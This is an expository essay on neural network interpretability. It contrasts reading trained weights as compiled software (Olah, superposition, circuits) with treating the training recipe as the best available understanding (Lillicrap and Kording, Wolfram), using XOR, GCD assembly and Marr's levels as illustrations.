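Kathleen Creel (2020) divided transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. In her terms, the reproducibility objection is right that a laboratory with good records can have excellent run transparency about its training, and it can have structural transparency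 too, since its programmers can read the training code. But the laboratory can still lack functional transparency about the trained network, because the training code specifies gradient descent rather than the algorithm that gradient descent produced in the network.

### "Just maths" and "grown, not crafted"

The dispute has since moved from psychology journals to blogs, podcasts and parliaments, mostly because of large language models. These are the networks behind chatbots, and they learn to predict the next word or piece of a word. One side says these models are just maths or statistics, with no mystery about them. The other says engineers grow them rather than craft them.

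In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the blogger SE Gyges accepts nearly everything the first side says, including that a language model is a stack of matrices, that training it takes ordinary calculus, and that it is literally autocomplete. Gyges calls "just statistics" "correct but misleading", because most people think of statistics as one or two numbers, while a model has billions of connected ones. The phrase also applies to every language model, so it does little to explain a particular one. Nobody can read the training code and work out what poem the model will write. Gyges remarks that engineers usually take a machine apart because its maker won't tell them how it works, but here they have to do it to machines they made themselves.

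*Why does gradient descent matter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that the two sides talk past each other because some engineers hear "nobody understands what goes on inside an AI" as "nobody understands the training process", and are naturally indignant. AI researchers do write readable code and know a great deal about what makes training go well, but that code adjusts the numbers, and the AI is the numbers. In terms of the questions at the start of this section, the engineers are explaining why the weights moved when their critics asked what the weights do.

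This kind of confusion has reached governments. If Anyone Builds It reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of networks, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to US senators, conceded under pressure that it wasn't true. The website picks examples to support its strong position on AI risk, but Casado's concession backs it up on this point.

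The "grown" argument shows that having the training code is not enough to understand the trained network. It does not show that this understanding is hard to get, since network A would be no harder to read if a training run had produced it. *If Anyone Builds It* also says that very little is known about the insides of current AIs, and estimates that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though it acknowledges that this figure was not calculated. This is a separate claim about how far research has got, and it needs its own evidence.

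### Where to look for the missing answers

Backpropagation doesn't explain what a network learned, so people look for an explanation in three places. Some look in the trained weights, which they think of as something like compiled software whose program a patient investigator can recover. Others think the training recipe is the best understanding anyone will get. Gyges takes this possibility seriously, because a very efficient network might have no explanation smaller than the network itself. A third group wants a theory of training that would derive from the recipe what the network will learn and how it will behave.

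Experiments could address much of this disagreement. If runs that differ only in their seed learn different algorithms, then the architecture and data don't determine which algorithm is learned, and even someone who knows the seed has to look at the weights to find out. If such runs learn the same algorithm, we can infer more from the training recipe, and a theory of training has a regularity to explain. Reading the weights depends on whether the learned algorithm has a description short enough for a person to use, and on whether researchers can tell a correct description from a plausible wrong one. A theory of training would have to make predictions that could fail, such as how often training on XOR will produce something like A and how often something like B, given the range of starting weights.

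People disagree partly because they want the understanding for different purposes. An engineer who wants to build a higher-scoring network can make a lot of progress with knowledge of training recipes. Someone deciding whether to trust an existing network on an untested input, such as (0.5, 0.5), needs to know which function it learned.

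## The case for reading trained weights as compiled software

A network's weights and architecture together determine every output, so anyone who wants to know which function it learned can look for the answer in the weights. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, compares this work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works out what software does without seeing its source code. On the home page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles, Olah's group asks whether people can turn language models into "human-understandable computer programs".

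### Binaries, processors and memory

Programmers write software as source code, a text with readable names and commands. A compiler translates this text into a binary, a long list of numbers that a processor can run. The binary does what the source code specified, but the compiler usually throws away the names and comments that helped people read the source code.

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), matches the parts of a running program with the parts of a network:

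| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Feature |

A processor gives each number in a binary a fixed meaning, such as "add these two values", and can run a spreadsheet or a game depending on the binary. Similarly, a network's architecture fixes what each weight multiplies and where the result goes. Networks A and B in the XOR example have the same architecture but compute different functions because their weights differ. A network's weights stay the same while it runs and its activations change with the input, just as a program's binary stays the same while its memory changes.

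A variable is a piece of memory that stands for something, such as the balance of a bank account. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve in a photograph, that the network represents with one unit or a combination of units. Olah thinks finding the features is arguably the central task, because nobody can understand an instruction without knowing what its variables mean. For example, the line y = x + 5 could add a delivery charge or move a spaceship, depending on what x and y stand for.

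*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers can easily observe every weight and activation in a network, and that the hard part is determining what those values represent. For example, one unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to cars. Its incoming weights are just grids of numbers until someone works out that they come from units that respond to windows and wheels. The weights then show that the car unit detects windows above wheels. People who reverse engineer compiled software make progress in a similar way, by naming the values in a processor's registers, the small slots that hold the numbers it is working on.

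Software and networks are made differently, though. Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how software engineers go from goals to source code and then to a binary. Training goes straight from an objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce something like that source code afterwards.

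### What the instructions and the build tool leave out

The following four lines are in assembly language, with one processor instruction per line. They run on the ARM processors found in many phones. The registers r0 and r1 each hold a positive whole number.

```
again:  CMP    r0, r1        compare r0 with r1
        SUBGT  r0, r0, r1    if r0 was greater, subtract r1 from r0
        SUBLT  r1, r1, r0    if r0 was less, subtract r0 from r1
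        BNE    again         if they were unequal, go back to the top
```

If the registers start with 48 and 36, they next hold 12 and 36, then 12 and 24, then 12 and 12, and the program stops. It has found 12, the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36, which is the largest number that divides both. The method works because any number that divides both 48 and 36 also divides their difference, so subtracting one from the other never changes which divisors they share. Once the two numbers are equal, that number is their greatest common divisor.

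None of the four instructions refers to divisors, and the same instructions appear in payroll systems and games. A reader can therefore understand every line without knowing that the program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Someone who does know this can predict that 1,000,000 and 999,999 will give 1, because consecutive numbers have no larger common divisor, while the processor needs 999,999 subtractions to reach the same answer.

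Knowing how the four lines were produced doesn't help much either. A person may have typed them or a compiler may have generated them, but even an expert on that compiler would have to read them to find out what they do.

People often conflate two claims about neural networks. "It's just matrix multiplication" describes the instruction set, and "it's just gradient descent" describes the build tool. Both are roughly true, but neither identifies the program. Gradient descent is also less like a compiler than the second claim suggests. A compiler starts from source code that already contains the program, so anyone who has the source can read that instead of the binary. Training starts from data and a loss, which specify the desired outputs on the training examples but not a method for producing them.

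In the 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls ordinary code "Software 1.0" and the weights of a neural network "Software 2.0", which people produce by adjusting datasets instead of writing the code directly. In a later post quoted by Willison (2025), he describes training as a search through the space of possible programs. He adds that the best predictor of success is whether a computer can check the results, since a network can then practise the task. Knowing how training works therefore helps predict which tasks a network is likely to master, but not which of the programs that master a task the search will find.

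### From the chip up to the task

We can describe a trained network at several levels, from the chips it runs on to the job people use it for. Each level supports different predictions.

| Level | What it explains | What someone who knows it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How chips store and combine numbers | Speed, power use and small rounding differences |
| Numerical operations | How multiplications, additions and ReLUs turn numbers into other numbers | The amount of arithmetic in each run |
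| Architecture | Which units can affect which others | What the network can't do, whatever its weights |
| Weights | How strongly each unit affects the next | The output for any single input, by running the network |
| Features and circuits | What the activations represent and how they combine | What happens if someone removes or changes a part |
| Learned algorithm | The steps from input to output | Outputs for whole classes of inputs, including failures |
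| Task | What people trained the network to do | Typical outputs on familiar inputs |

The two lowest levels are the same for nearly all networks, so they can't explain how one differs from another. The architecture is more specific, because it limits what a particular network can do. For example, a network with no hidden units can't compute XOR, whatever its weights. Olah says that a language model needs more than one layer to form induction heads, which are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next.

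*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the record of a single run at the level of the weights the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output. Every network has one for every input, but it is usually too long to be illuminating.

Network A shows what the next two levels add. Its first hidden unit holds the sum of the inputs, and its second holds the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Someone who knows this can predict that without the second unit the network would get only (1, 1) wrong, giving 2 instead of 0. The algorithm, which takes the sum and subtracts twice the excess, gives an output for every input, while the task, XOR, specifies outputs only for the four training cases.

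A higher-level description is easier to use because it leaves out details, but its predictions sometimes fail for the same reason. Given 0 and 5, the assembly program subtracts 0 from 5 forever. Someone who knew only the task would expect it to return 5, the greatest common divisor of 0 and 5. You can predict the infinite loop from the algorithm without knowing anything about ARM chips.

### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

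Neuroscientists had a version of this scheme long before anyone trained large networks. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that researchers should explain a phenomenon at the right level. He thought it hopeless to study the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, through the transistors of the IBM 370 running it. He also said that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers, because making sense of feathers requires aerodynamics.

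David Marr described systems at three levels. The computational level specifies the goal, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The algorithmic level specifies how the system represents the inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level specifies how a brain or a machine carries out those steps. In the assembly example, the goal is to find the greatest common divisor, the algorithm is repeated subtraction, and the implementation is four ARM instructions on a chip. Another program could find the same divisor by factoring both numbers into primes, and a person could do the repeated subtraction with pencil and paper.

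*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so an explanation may need parts from both levels. Olah, for example, says there is no simpler explanation of his car detector than showing how the window and wheel detectors connect to it, and concludes that "The weights are the code." Some researchers who use networks as models of the mind go further and doubt that many aspects of human behaviour have a functional explanation at all. Something similar could be true of a language model, in which case a tidy algorithm would describe it only approximately.

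The neuroscientist Pillow (2024) used to teach Marr's scheme of levels with enthusiasm but turned against it, partly because of the rise of deep learning and partly because Marr's own programme for explaining vision failed. He argues that the levels don't fit many kinds of research and that Marr was too insistent on one correct approach. This is a reason not to treat the levels as a compulsory order of work, but knowing a program's instructions is still different from knowing what the program computes.

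The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances that people take when predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict an object's behavior from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett's example was a chess computer. A human opponent can best predict its moves by asking what a good player would do.

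The intentional stance works well on chatbots, without any knowledge of their weights. A user who assumes that a chatbot is trying to be helpful will predict most of its replies. But that user will expect sensible behaviour, and so won't foresee the cases where the learned algorithm does something else. To find those cases in advance, researchers need an account of what each part of the network does, which is something like taking the design stance. No engineer chose what a network's hidden units do, but Dennett didn't think the design stance required an engineer. He applied it to hearts and other products of evolution.

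### The training recipe is the network's history

The table of levels leaves out the training recipe, except for the architecture, which is also part of the finished network. If someone typed the nine weights of network A into a computer by hand, the result would be identical to the trained network A, from the numerical operations up to the learned algorithm. It would have the same features and make the same mistakes. The recipe explains how the trained network got its weights, but it doesn't describe either network.

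Training is itself a computation with its own levels of analysis, which are easy to confuse with those of the trained network. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply Marr's scheme to machine learning. One of their examples is the Deep Q-Network, a system that learns to choose actions that earn rewards. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), they place its learning algorithm at the algorithmic level, and its architecture, optimiser and settings at the implementation level. This is a sensible analysis of the learning process, but researchers who ask for the trained network's algorithm want the steps by which it chooses an action, which don't include gradient descent.

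Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr, updates the scheme in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) to reflect three decades of change in computing and neuroscience. According to Neuralize Lab's *Poggio's proposal for revised "Levels of Understanding" framework*, he thinks a full understanding must include how an organism learns, and he would add evolution to the levels because it shaped the organism's ability to learn.

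Part of this disagreement is about the word "level". Poggio lists what a science of intelligence should cover, and learning belongs there, especially for people who want to build machines that learn. Marr's original levels describe one system as it works now. The two lists conflict only if someone substitutes an account of learning for an account of what learning produced. How a system learned can still be good evidence about how it works, just as knowing which compiler produced a binary helps a reverse engineer.

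### Describing behaviour without listing inputs

Olah's main argument for reading weights starts with the number of possible inputs, which is too large for anyone to understand a network by going through them one at a time. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, and every extra pixel doubles the number.

The assembly program has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each register can hold any of about two billion positive numbers, so there are roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 146 years. Yet four lines of code determine the result for every pair, and a short argument about shared divisors proves that the result is correct. As Olah puts it, code gives a description of a program's behaviour that doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the input. He wants the same kind of description for networks,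 which also have a finite number of weights.

Even if we consider only realistic inputs, which make up a tiny part of the whole space, they still vary in an enormous number of ways. Olah once favoured this approach but gave it up for that reason. An arbitrary object can enter almost any photograph from any side, and the result is another realistic photograph. Researchers can also study toy networks with few inputs, but then they learn about a different network. If they examine how a large network behaves close to one particular input, they learn only about that small neighbourhood.

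Safety researchers care about this argument because they want to make claims that hold for all inputs, such as Olah's example that a model will never deliberately do a particular harmful thing in any situation. Testing can't establish this, but a complete list of the model's features and circuits might, if it showed that no feature takes part in deliberately doing the thing. Olah calls the idea ambitious and "kind of crazy", and says the field is far from achieving it.

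The weights are a shorter description than a list of inputs, but the argument doesn't show that a person can understand them. Four instructions are easy to think about, but the largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights when Olah wrote his essay. He answers that a compiled operating system is also huge, and that people often manage to understand such programs eventually. This comparison holds only to the extent that trained networks resemble written programs.

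### A program that nobody wrote

A reverse engineer who studies a binary knows that readable source code once existed. Someone understood the program, at least in pieces, so an explanation that people can understand must be possible. Nobody has this assurance about a neural network. *The Urgency of Interpretability* contrasts language models with a food delivery app, much as *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts them with Deep Blue. Dario Amodei, who wrote the former, runs Anthropic, which sells language models and wants to sell interpretability as an advantage, but the point doesn't depend on trusting him.

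This seems to me the most serious gap in the analogy, and Olah only partly closes it. He describes turning weights into code as finding the fundamental units of the network's computation and working out how they combine, rather than producing something like Python, and he allows that some units may match no human concept. Such an account doesn't require a lost original. Biologists explain how cells work although nobody wrote them. But explanations in biology can remain incomplete for centuries, and without an original text to compare against, researchers need other ways to tell a correct account of a network from a plausible one.

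Programmers divide their programs into modules, sections with separate jobs and limited interaction, because these are easier to manage. That reason doesn't apply to training. Olah thinks modules help but doesn't think they are what makes understanding possible. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to read, but he finds the prospect of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". If a network's features are understandable, each weight connects two things with known meanings, so researchers can study the weights one at a time.

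Some networks also develop a division of labour without anyone assigning it. A well-known image network from 2012 ran on two chips, so it was split into two halves that exchanged information only at certain layers. After training, the first layer had mostly black-and-white edge detectors in one half and colour detectors in the other. InceptionV1 has several branches. Olah describes one that specialises in colour contrast, another that contains the curve detectors along with detectors for fur and eyes, and a third that specialises in three-dimensional shape. When researchers analysed connection strengths in networks without branches, they found a similar grouping.

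The grouping fades in the later layers of image networks, and Olah's team doesn't see it in language models. Olah guesses that it is there but hidden, though he hasn't yet confirmed this. Another option is to train networks to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections, and then find small circuits that they can mostly interpret. This produces more readable networks, but it can't show that ordinary networks were already readable.

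### Several features in one unit

The greatest practical obstacle to reading weights as software is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Some units in image networks respond to unrelated things, such as poetry and dice. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and superposition is the leading explanation for them.

The analogy with software suggests why units would have clean meanings. Processors have instructions that work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep each value in its own bytes. Similarly, a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives features some tendency to line up with units during training. But storing extra features may reduce a network's loss more than keeping the existing ones separate.

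Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with very small networks. Each network received a list of feature values x, compressed it into a shorter list h, and tried to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, Wᵀ is the transpose of W, and b is a list of biases. The loss was the squared error, with a larger penalty for mistakes on more important features. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two numbers. When the features were active all the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the researchers made the features sparser, so that each was zero on more inputs, the network stored more of them, eventually all five. A version without the ReLU never stored more than two.

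A network can represent five features with two numbers by giving each feature a direction of length 1 that points to a different corner of a regular pentagon. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others. If every bias is −0.31 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the network reconstructs feature 1 as 0.69 and the ReLU sets the other four to zero. Slightly longer directions and a matching bias would raise the 0.69 to 1.

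Suppose that features 1 and 3 are both active. The sum of their directions points at feature 2, which lies between them. The network outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is inactive, and nothing for features 1 and 3. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the rest, this kind of error happens on only about one input in 2,000. A network that stored just two features would lose information on about 3% of inputs.

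Either of the two numbers in h is hard to interpret on its own. The first is 1 when feature 1 is active, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4, so it responds to all five features and has no separate meaning. A programmer would get the same effect by storing five variables in two memory slots and counting on the program to rarely need more than one at a time.

Elhage and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. A unit could also have several meanings without any superposition, for example if a network had only as many features as units but the features' directions didn't line up with the units. Polysemantic units are common, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the roughly 307,000 units in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations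 accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 units, fewer than 2%. Some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's limitations.

Chris Olah expects language models to have more superposition than image networks because their features are rarer. A single photograph can contain dozens of vertical edges. Many language models can identify Olah, though he estimates that his name appears at most once in a hundred million words. Language models have a vast number of such rare features, so they can store many of them on top of each other with little interference.

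He responds to superposition by looking for directions instead of units. If the features are directions that several units share, a method that finds the directions can recover the variables. Amodei reports that researchers at Anthropic used one such method, the sparse autoencoder, to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found would be a small fraction of the total.

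### Reading the connections between features

Even a perfect list of features might not be enough, because the connections between features get compressed too. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this on a single-layer language model with about 2.9 million weights. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Giving every token its own influence on the prediction of every other token would take almost 17 million separate connections. But all this information passes through a bottleneck of 256 numbers, so training can't set the connections independently, and strengthening a useful one also changes others.

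The researchers wrote out all of the connections, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, features and predictions. One of the model's tokens is "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE. Its strongest direct connection makes the model more likely to continue with "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections nearly always outweigh this one, but whenever it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse.

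In a binary, this would be like finding a prominent instruction that calls for the wrong result and that the rest of the program routinely overrides. A researcher who assumed that large weights matter most would misread the circuit. Connection size is sometimes informative, though, since the strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text did predict pieces of Chinese characters.

Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the connections by how much each one changed the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33, but left around a hundred million connections. When they measured a random sample directly, nearly half of the connections reduced the loss on average, so interpreting every useful connection would still mean interpreting tens of millions. They estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide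 90% of the total benefit, but even these would outnumber the model's original weights. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a shorter description, but they haven't found one.

### As hard as the Linux kernel

Olah thinks interpretability might be very hard, and he complains that people treat it as either trivial or impossible. He usually compares it to reverse engineering the binary of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, with no prior knowledge of the kernel. He suspects that any interesting neural network is harder still. He expects people to start with small parts of a network that they can understand thoroughly and gradually extend them.

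The comparison is a fair warning about the amount of work but a weaker reason for optimism, because thousands of programmers have kept the kernel's source code readable enough for others to change, and that order helps a reverse engineer. Researchers' access to networks gives Olah better grounds for hope. A neuroscientist can record only some of the cells in a brain and usually doesn't know the strength of their connections. Someone studying a network can see every weight, record every activation without damaging anything, change any part, and give a colleague an exact copy. This access doesn't guarantee understanding, since standard neuroscience methods revealed little about how a simple microprocessor works, even with complete data.

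Olah worries less about the size of networks than about superposition. He thinks AI tools could automate much of the reading, and repeated patterns could shorten it. In InceptionV1, for example, the curve detectors for different angles have similar incoming weights, rotated to match, so understanding one makes the others much easier to understand. But if researchers can't separate superposed features, they can't be sure they have found them all, and a rare feature they missed could produce behaviour nobody has seen.

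## The case that the training recipe is the best understanding available

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, base their case on the fact that the code that trains a network is short and easy to read, even though the trained network may be as hard to read as Linux is to reverse engineer. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and students understand those lines after taking a course on the subject. The trained network has millions of weights that anyone can inspect, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know feels able to say how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through the rules by which networks develop and learn.

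One practical argument is that an engineer who knows the architecture, the loss and the learning rule can change any of them and train a network for a new task. Someone who has only the finished weights, and doesn't know how training works, can do little except run the same task again. In 2019 researchers were removing units, visualising them and searching for images that fooled a network, but Lillicrap and Kording thought none of this had taught engineers enough to build better networks. When engineers looked inside a network, they mostly plotted activations and derivatives to check whether learning had stalled, which helped them fix the training but told them little about what the network computed.

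### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording also think that people have only ever understood systems they could describe compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, is unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, which by their rough estimate has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games. They suspect that Go needs a very long list of rules, and that however many a player has learned, the rest would still improve their play a lot. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success.

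A game can have a huge number of possible plays and still have a simple strategy. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 10,000, and whoever takes the last stone wins. There are more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ ways to play this game, but a player can play perfectly by leaving a multiple of four whenever possible. The case for Go being incompressible therefore rests on people having looked for a pattern and not found one.

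Lillicrap and Kording give a better reason to expect networks to be hard to compress. The world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Engineers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, couldn't easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many for a person to make sense of.

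AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the argument to today's models, whose weights fill terabytes. It suggests that if a paragraph could capture what such a model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

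*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. There are fewer short descriptions than long programs, so fewer than one in a thousand programs of a given length can have a description more than ten bits shorter. The paper concludes that we shouldn't expect generic settings of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm. This is correct, but training doesn't produce generic settings. Similarly, almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like television static, but photographs compress well because their pixels aren't arranged at random.

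There is some reason to expect training to favour compact rules. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) cites a result that any model that predicts data can also compress it. Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of modern language models, infers that a network can predict text very well only by extracting the rules behind it, much as Kepler condensed two decades of planetary observations into three laws. That may hold for grammar or arithmetic, but facts about balloons can't be condensed into laws. A language model needs both rules and facts, so we can infer little from the total length of its description about whether any particular ability has a short one.

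### A long book with a short rule

The AI Frontiers argument goes wrong because an explanation of how a system works can leave out most of what the system stores. A telephone directory, for example, is close to incompressible, since no formula generates the numbers. But someone who knows that the entries are in alphabetical order by surname can look up a person's number and predict what will happen if somebody shuffles the pages, even though that rule contains none of the numbers.

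Networks might be like this, with a long list of facts and a few short procedures for using them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to hope so. It relies on a result that deep networks of manageable size can approximate any function built from simple steps that each depend on only a few inputs. The result doesn't show that a trained network uses the same simple steps, so the paper adds a principle it calls explanatory optimism, roughly that people can understand the important behaviour of a capable system.

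Short descriptions of a network's parts can also mislead if researchers describe only the easiest parts. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which expresses hope for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small early language model, acknowledges that randomly chosen units and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits its researchers isolate. AI Frontiers adds that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases, which a summary leaves out. Unusual cases are often the dangerous ones, so this is a serious objection to relying on a summary for safety, though the training recipe doesn't describe those cases either.

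### What the hundred lines leave out

The training code is short partly because it doesn't include the data. ImageNet's standard training set has more than a million photographs, and without them the code doesn't determine any of the trained weights. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this, dividing the account of a network into principles that are compact and data that nobody can communicate compactly. They hope to understand how the principles turn the data into a working system.

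However, this division is a problem for their standard, because the compact part of the recipe doesn't determine the network on its own, and adding the data and seed makes the recipe no longer compact.

Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, doubt that code is understandable because it is compact. They imagine a model with 1,000 weights and a program with 10,000 lines of code. People would understand the program better, they argue, because programmers know every level of description between one line and the behaviour of the whole program, and can say what a mistake in that line would do. Engineers often can't say what a mistake in a network's architecture would do.

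Ierusalem and Senin also propose a test that poses a problem for the recipe view. If told that the best model for a task has 100 layers, someone who understood neural networks could say that 101 would be better. In practice, engineers usually train both and compare them.

Training may be hard to understand even for people who can see all of it. Stein and Raidl (2026) call this learning opacity in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. An engineer who has the initial weights, the data and the update rule may still be surprised by "grokking", in which a network starts to get new cases right long after it has fitted its training examples. The paper traces the difficulty to three features of training. Small differences in the initial weights can grow, each update changes the gradient that determines the next update, and the course of training depends on the particular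 data. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible, because removing these features would change how networks learn. If so, people who favor the recipe because the weights are hard to understand face the same difficulty with training. Mathematical theories of training are meant to reduce that difficulty, but the 100 lines of code don't contain one.

### Why a trained network is not like a gas

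Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a level between single cells and whole behaviour. They take physics as their model. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could list their positions and speeds. Yet anyone who knows the air's temperature, pressure and volume can predict that halving the volume at the same temperature will double the pressure.

Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison. Gas molecules of one kind are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of past collisions, so an average captures what matters about them. Brain cells may all differ from one another, and a cell can carry effects of events as far back as the animal's birth. Weights aren't interchangeable either. Swapping the two output weights of network A, 1 and −2, changes its output for the input (0, 1) from 1 to −2.

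This is a good reason not to expect a "temperature" of a neural network that explains how it recognises cats, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of summary. The transistors in a computer have different roles, and its memory can hold data for years, yet "this program finds the greatest common divisor" is a short and accurate description of what some of the transistors are doing. Unlike an average, which works when the parts are alike, this kind of description works when different parts are organised.

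Lillicrap and Kording also argue that no compact model of the brain could work in a domain as complicated as everyday vision, though they accept that a rough model can be useful for something simpler, such as eye movements. Research on arm movements suggests that rough models can be quite useful there too. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, describes a simple formula that researchers used for nearly three decades to work out intended arm movements from recordings of the motor cortex. It assumed that a typical cell's firing follows a cosine curve as the direction of movement changes, and that the cells' preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers now think both assumptions are false. Newer methods predict movements better but are harder to understand, so scientists may have to choose between an accurate model and one they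 can reason with.

### Objectives, learning rules and architectures

Richards and colleagues (2019), including Lillicrap and Kording, proposed three terms for describing the recipe behind both brains and artificial networks: the objective that learning improves, the rule by which it changes connections, and the architecture. A neuroscientist who finds cells that respond to edges would then ask which objective, learning rule and architecture could have produced them, instead of cataloguing what each cell does.

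The proposal suits brains especially well because nobody can read all their connections, and the genetic instructions they start from have a known maximum size. Lillicrap and Kording note that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, and that most of its 20,000 or so genes surely have nothing to do with storing information for the brain. Anything the genome specifies about learning has to fit within that limit, while what a person learns comes from a lifetime of experience.

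Researchers have since used the scheme to build many candidate models and compare them with brain recordings. *Beyond the reducing valve* lists training data as a fourth thing to vary, and cites a large comparison in which very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. The paper takes this as a sign that researchers should explore a wide range of designs. The result also means that researchers can't tell from a good match which recipe the brain follows.

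### Wolfram's wall of found stones

Lillicrap and Kording argue that the trained weights may contain too many facts to summarise. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, makes the stronger claim in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training usually finds some complicated computation that "just happens" to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism. He compares the outcome to a wall made of whatever stones were lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones fitted together.

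His argument uses computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find out what a process will do any faster than by running every step. He illustrates it with cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change together according to a fixed rule. One of his automata has three colours and a rule with 27 entries, one for each combination of colours in a cell and its two neighbours. Wolfram wanted a pattern to survive for exactly 40 steps and then die out. He changed one entry at a time at random and rejected changes that moved the lifetime further from 40. This simple search succeeded repeatedly, and the successful rules worked in different, complicated ways that looked nothing like engineering.

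In a related experiment, each cell could follow either of two rules, and the pattern had to last exactly 50 steps. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, with one copy of the second rule in the right place. Random changes usually produced a messier one. This is his best evidence, because it shows that a search can miss an understandable solution.

Wolfram's discrete systems are very different from language models. Their goal of dying out after exactly 40 steps is arbitrary and gives a search no regularities to exploit, whereas sentences and photographs have regularities such as grammar and edges. The systems also improved through random changes instead of gradients. Wolfram trained ordinary networks with about 100 weights and found them hard to interpret too, but he judged this mostly by looking at pictures of their internal values. The four assembly instructions for the greatest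 common divisor would look just as arbitrary to anyone who hadn't worked out what they do.

Wolfram himself allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist, and says that scientists find the laws of nature in such pockets. He doubts that the pockets in a trained network coincide with the things people want to know. Whether they do depends on the particular network, and he can't settle that with his automata. His view doesn't favour the recipe as a source of understanding either, since he also expects no traditional mathematical science of machine learning.

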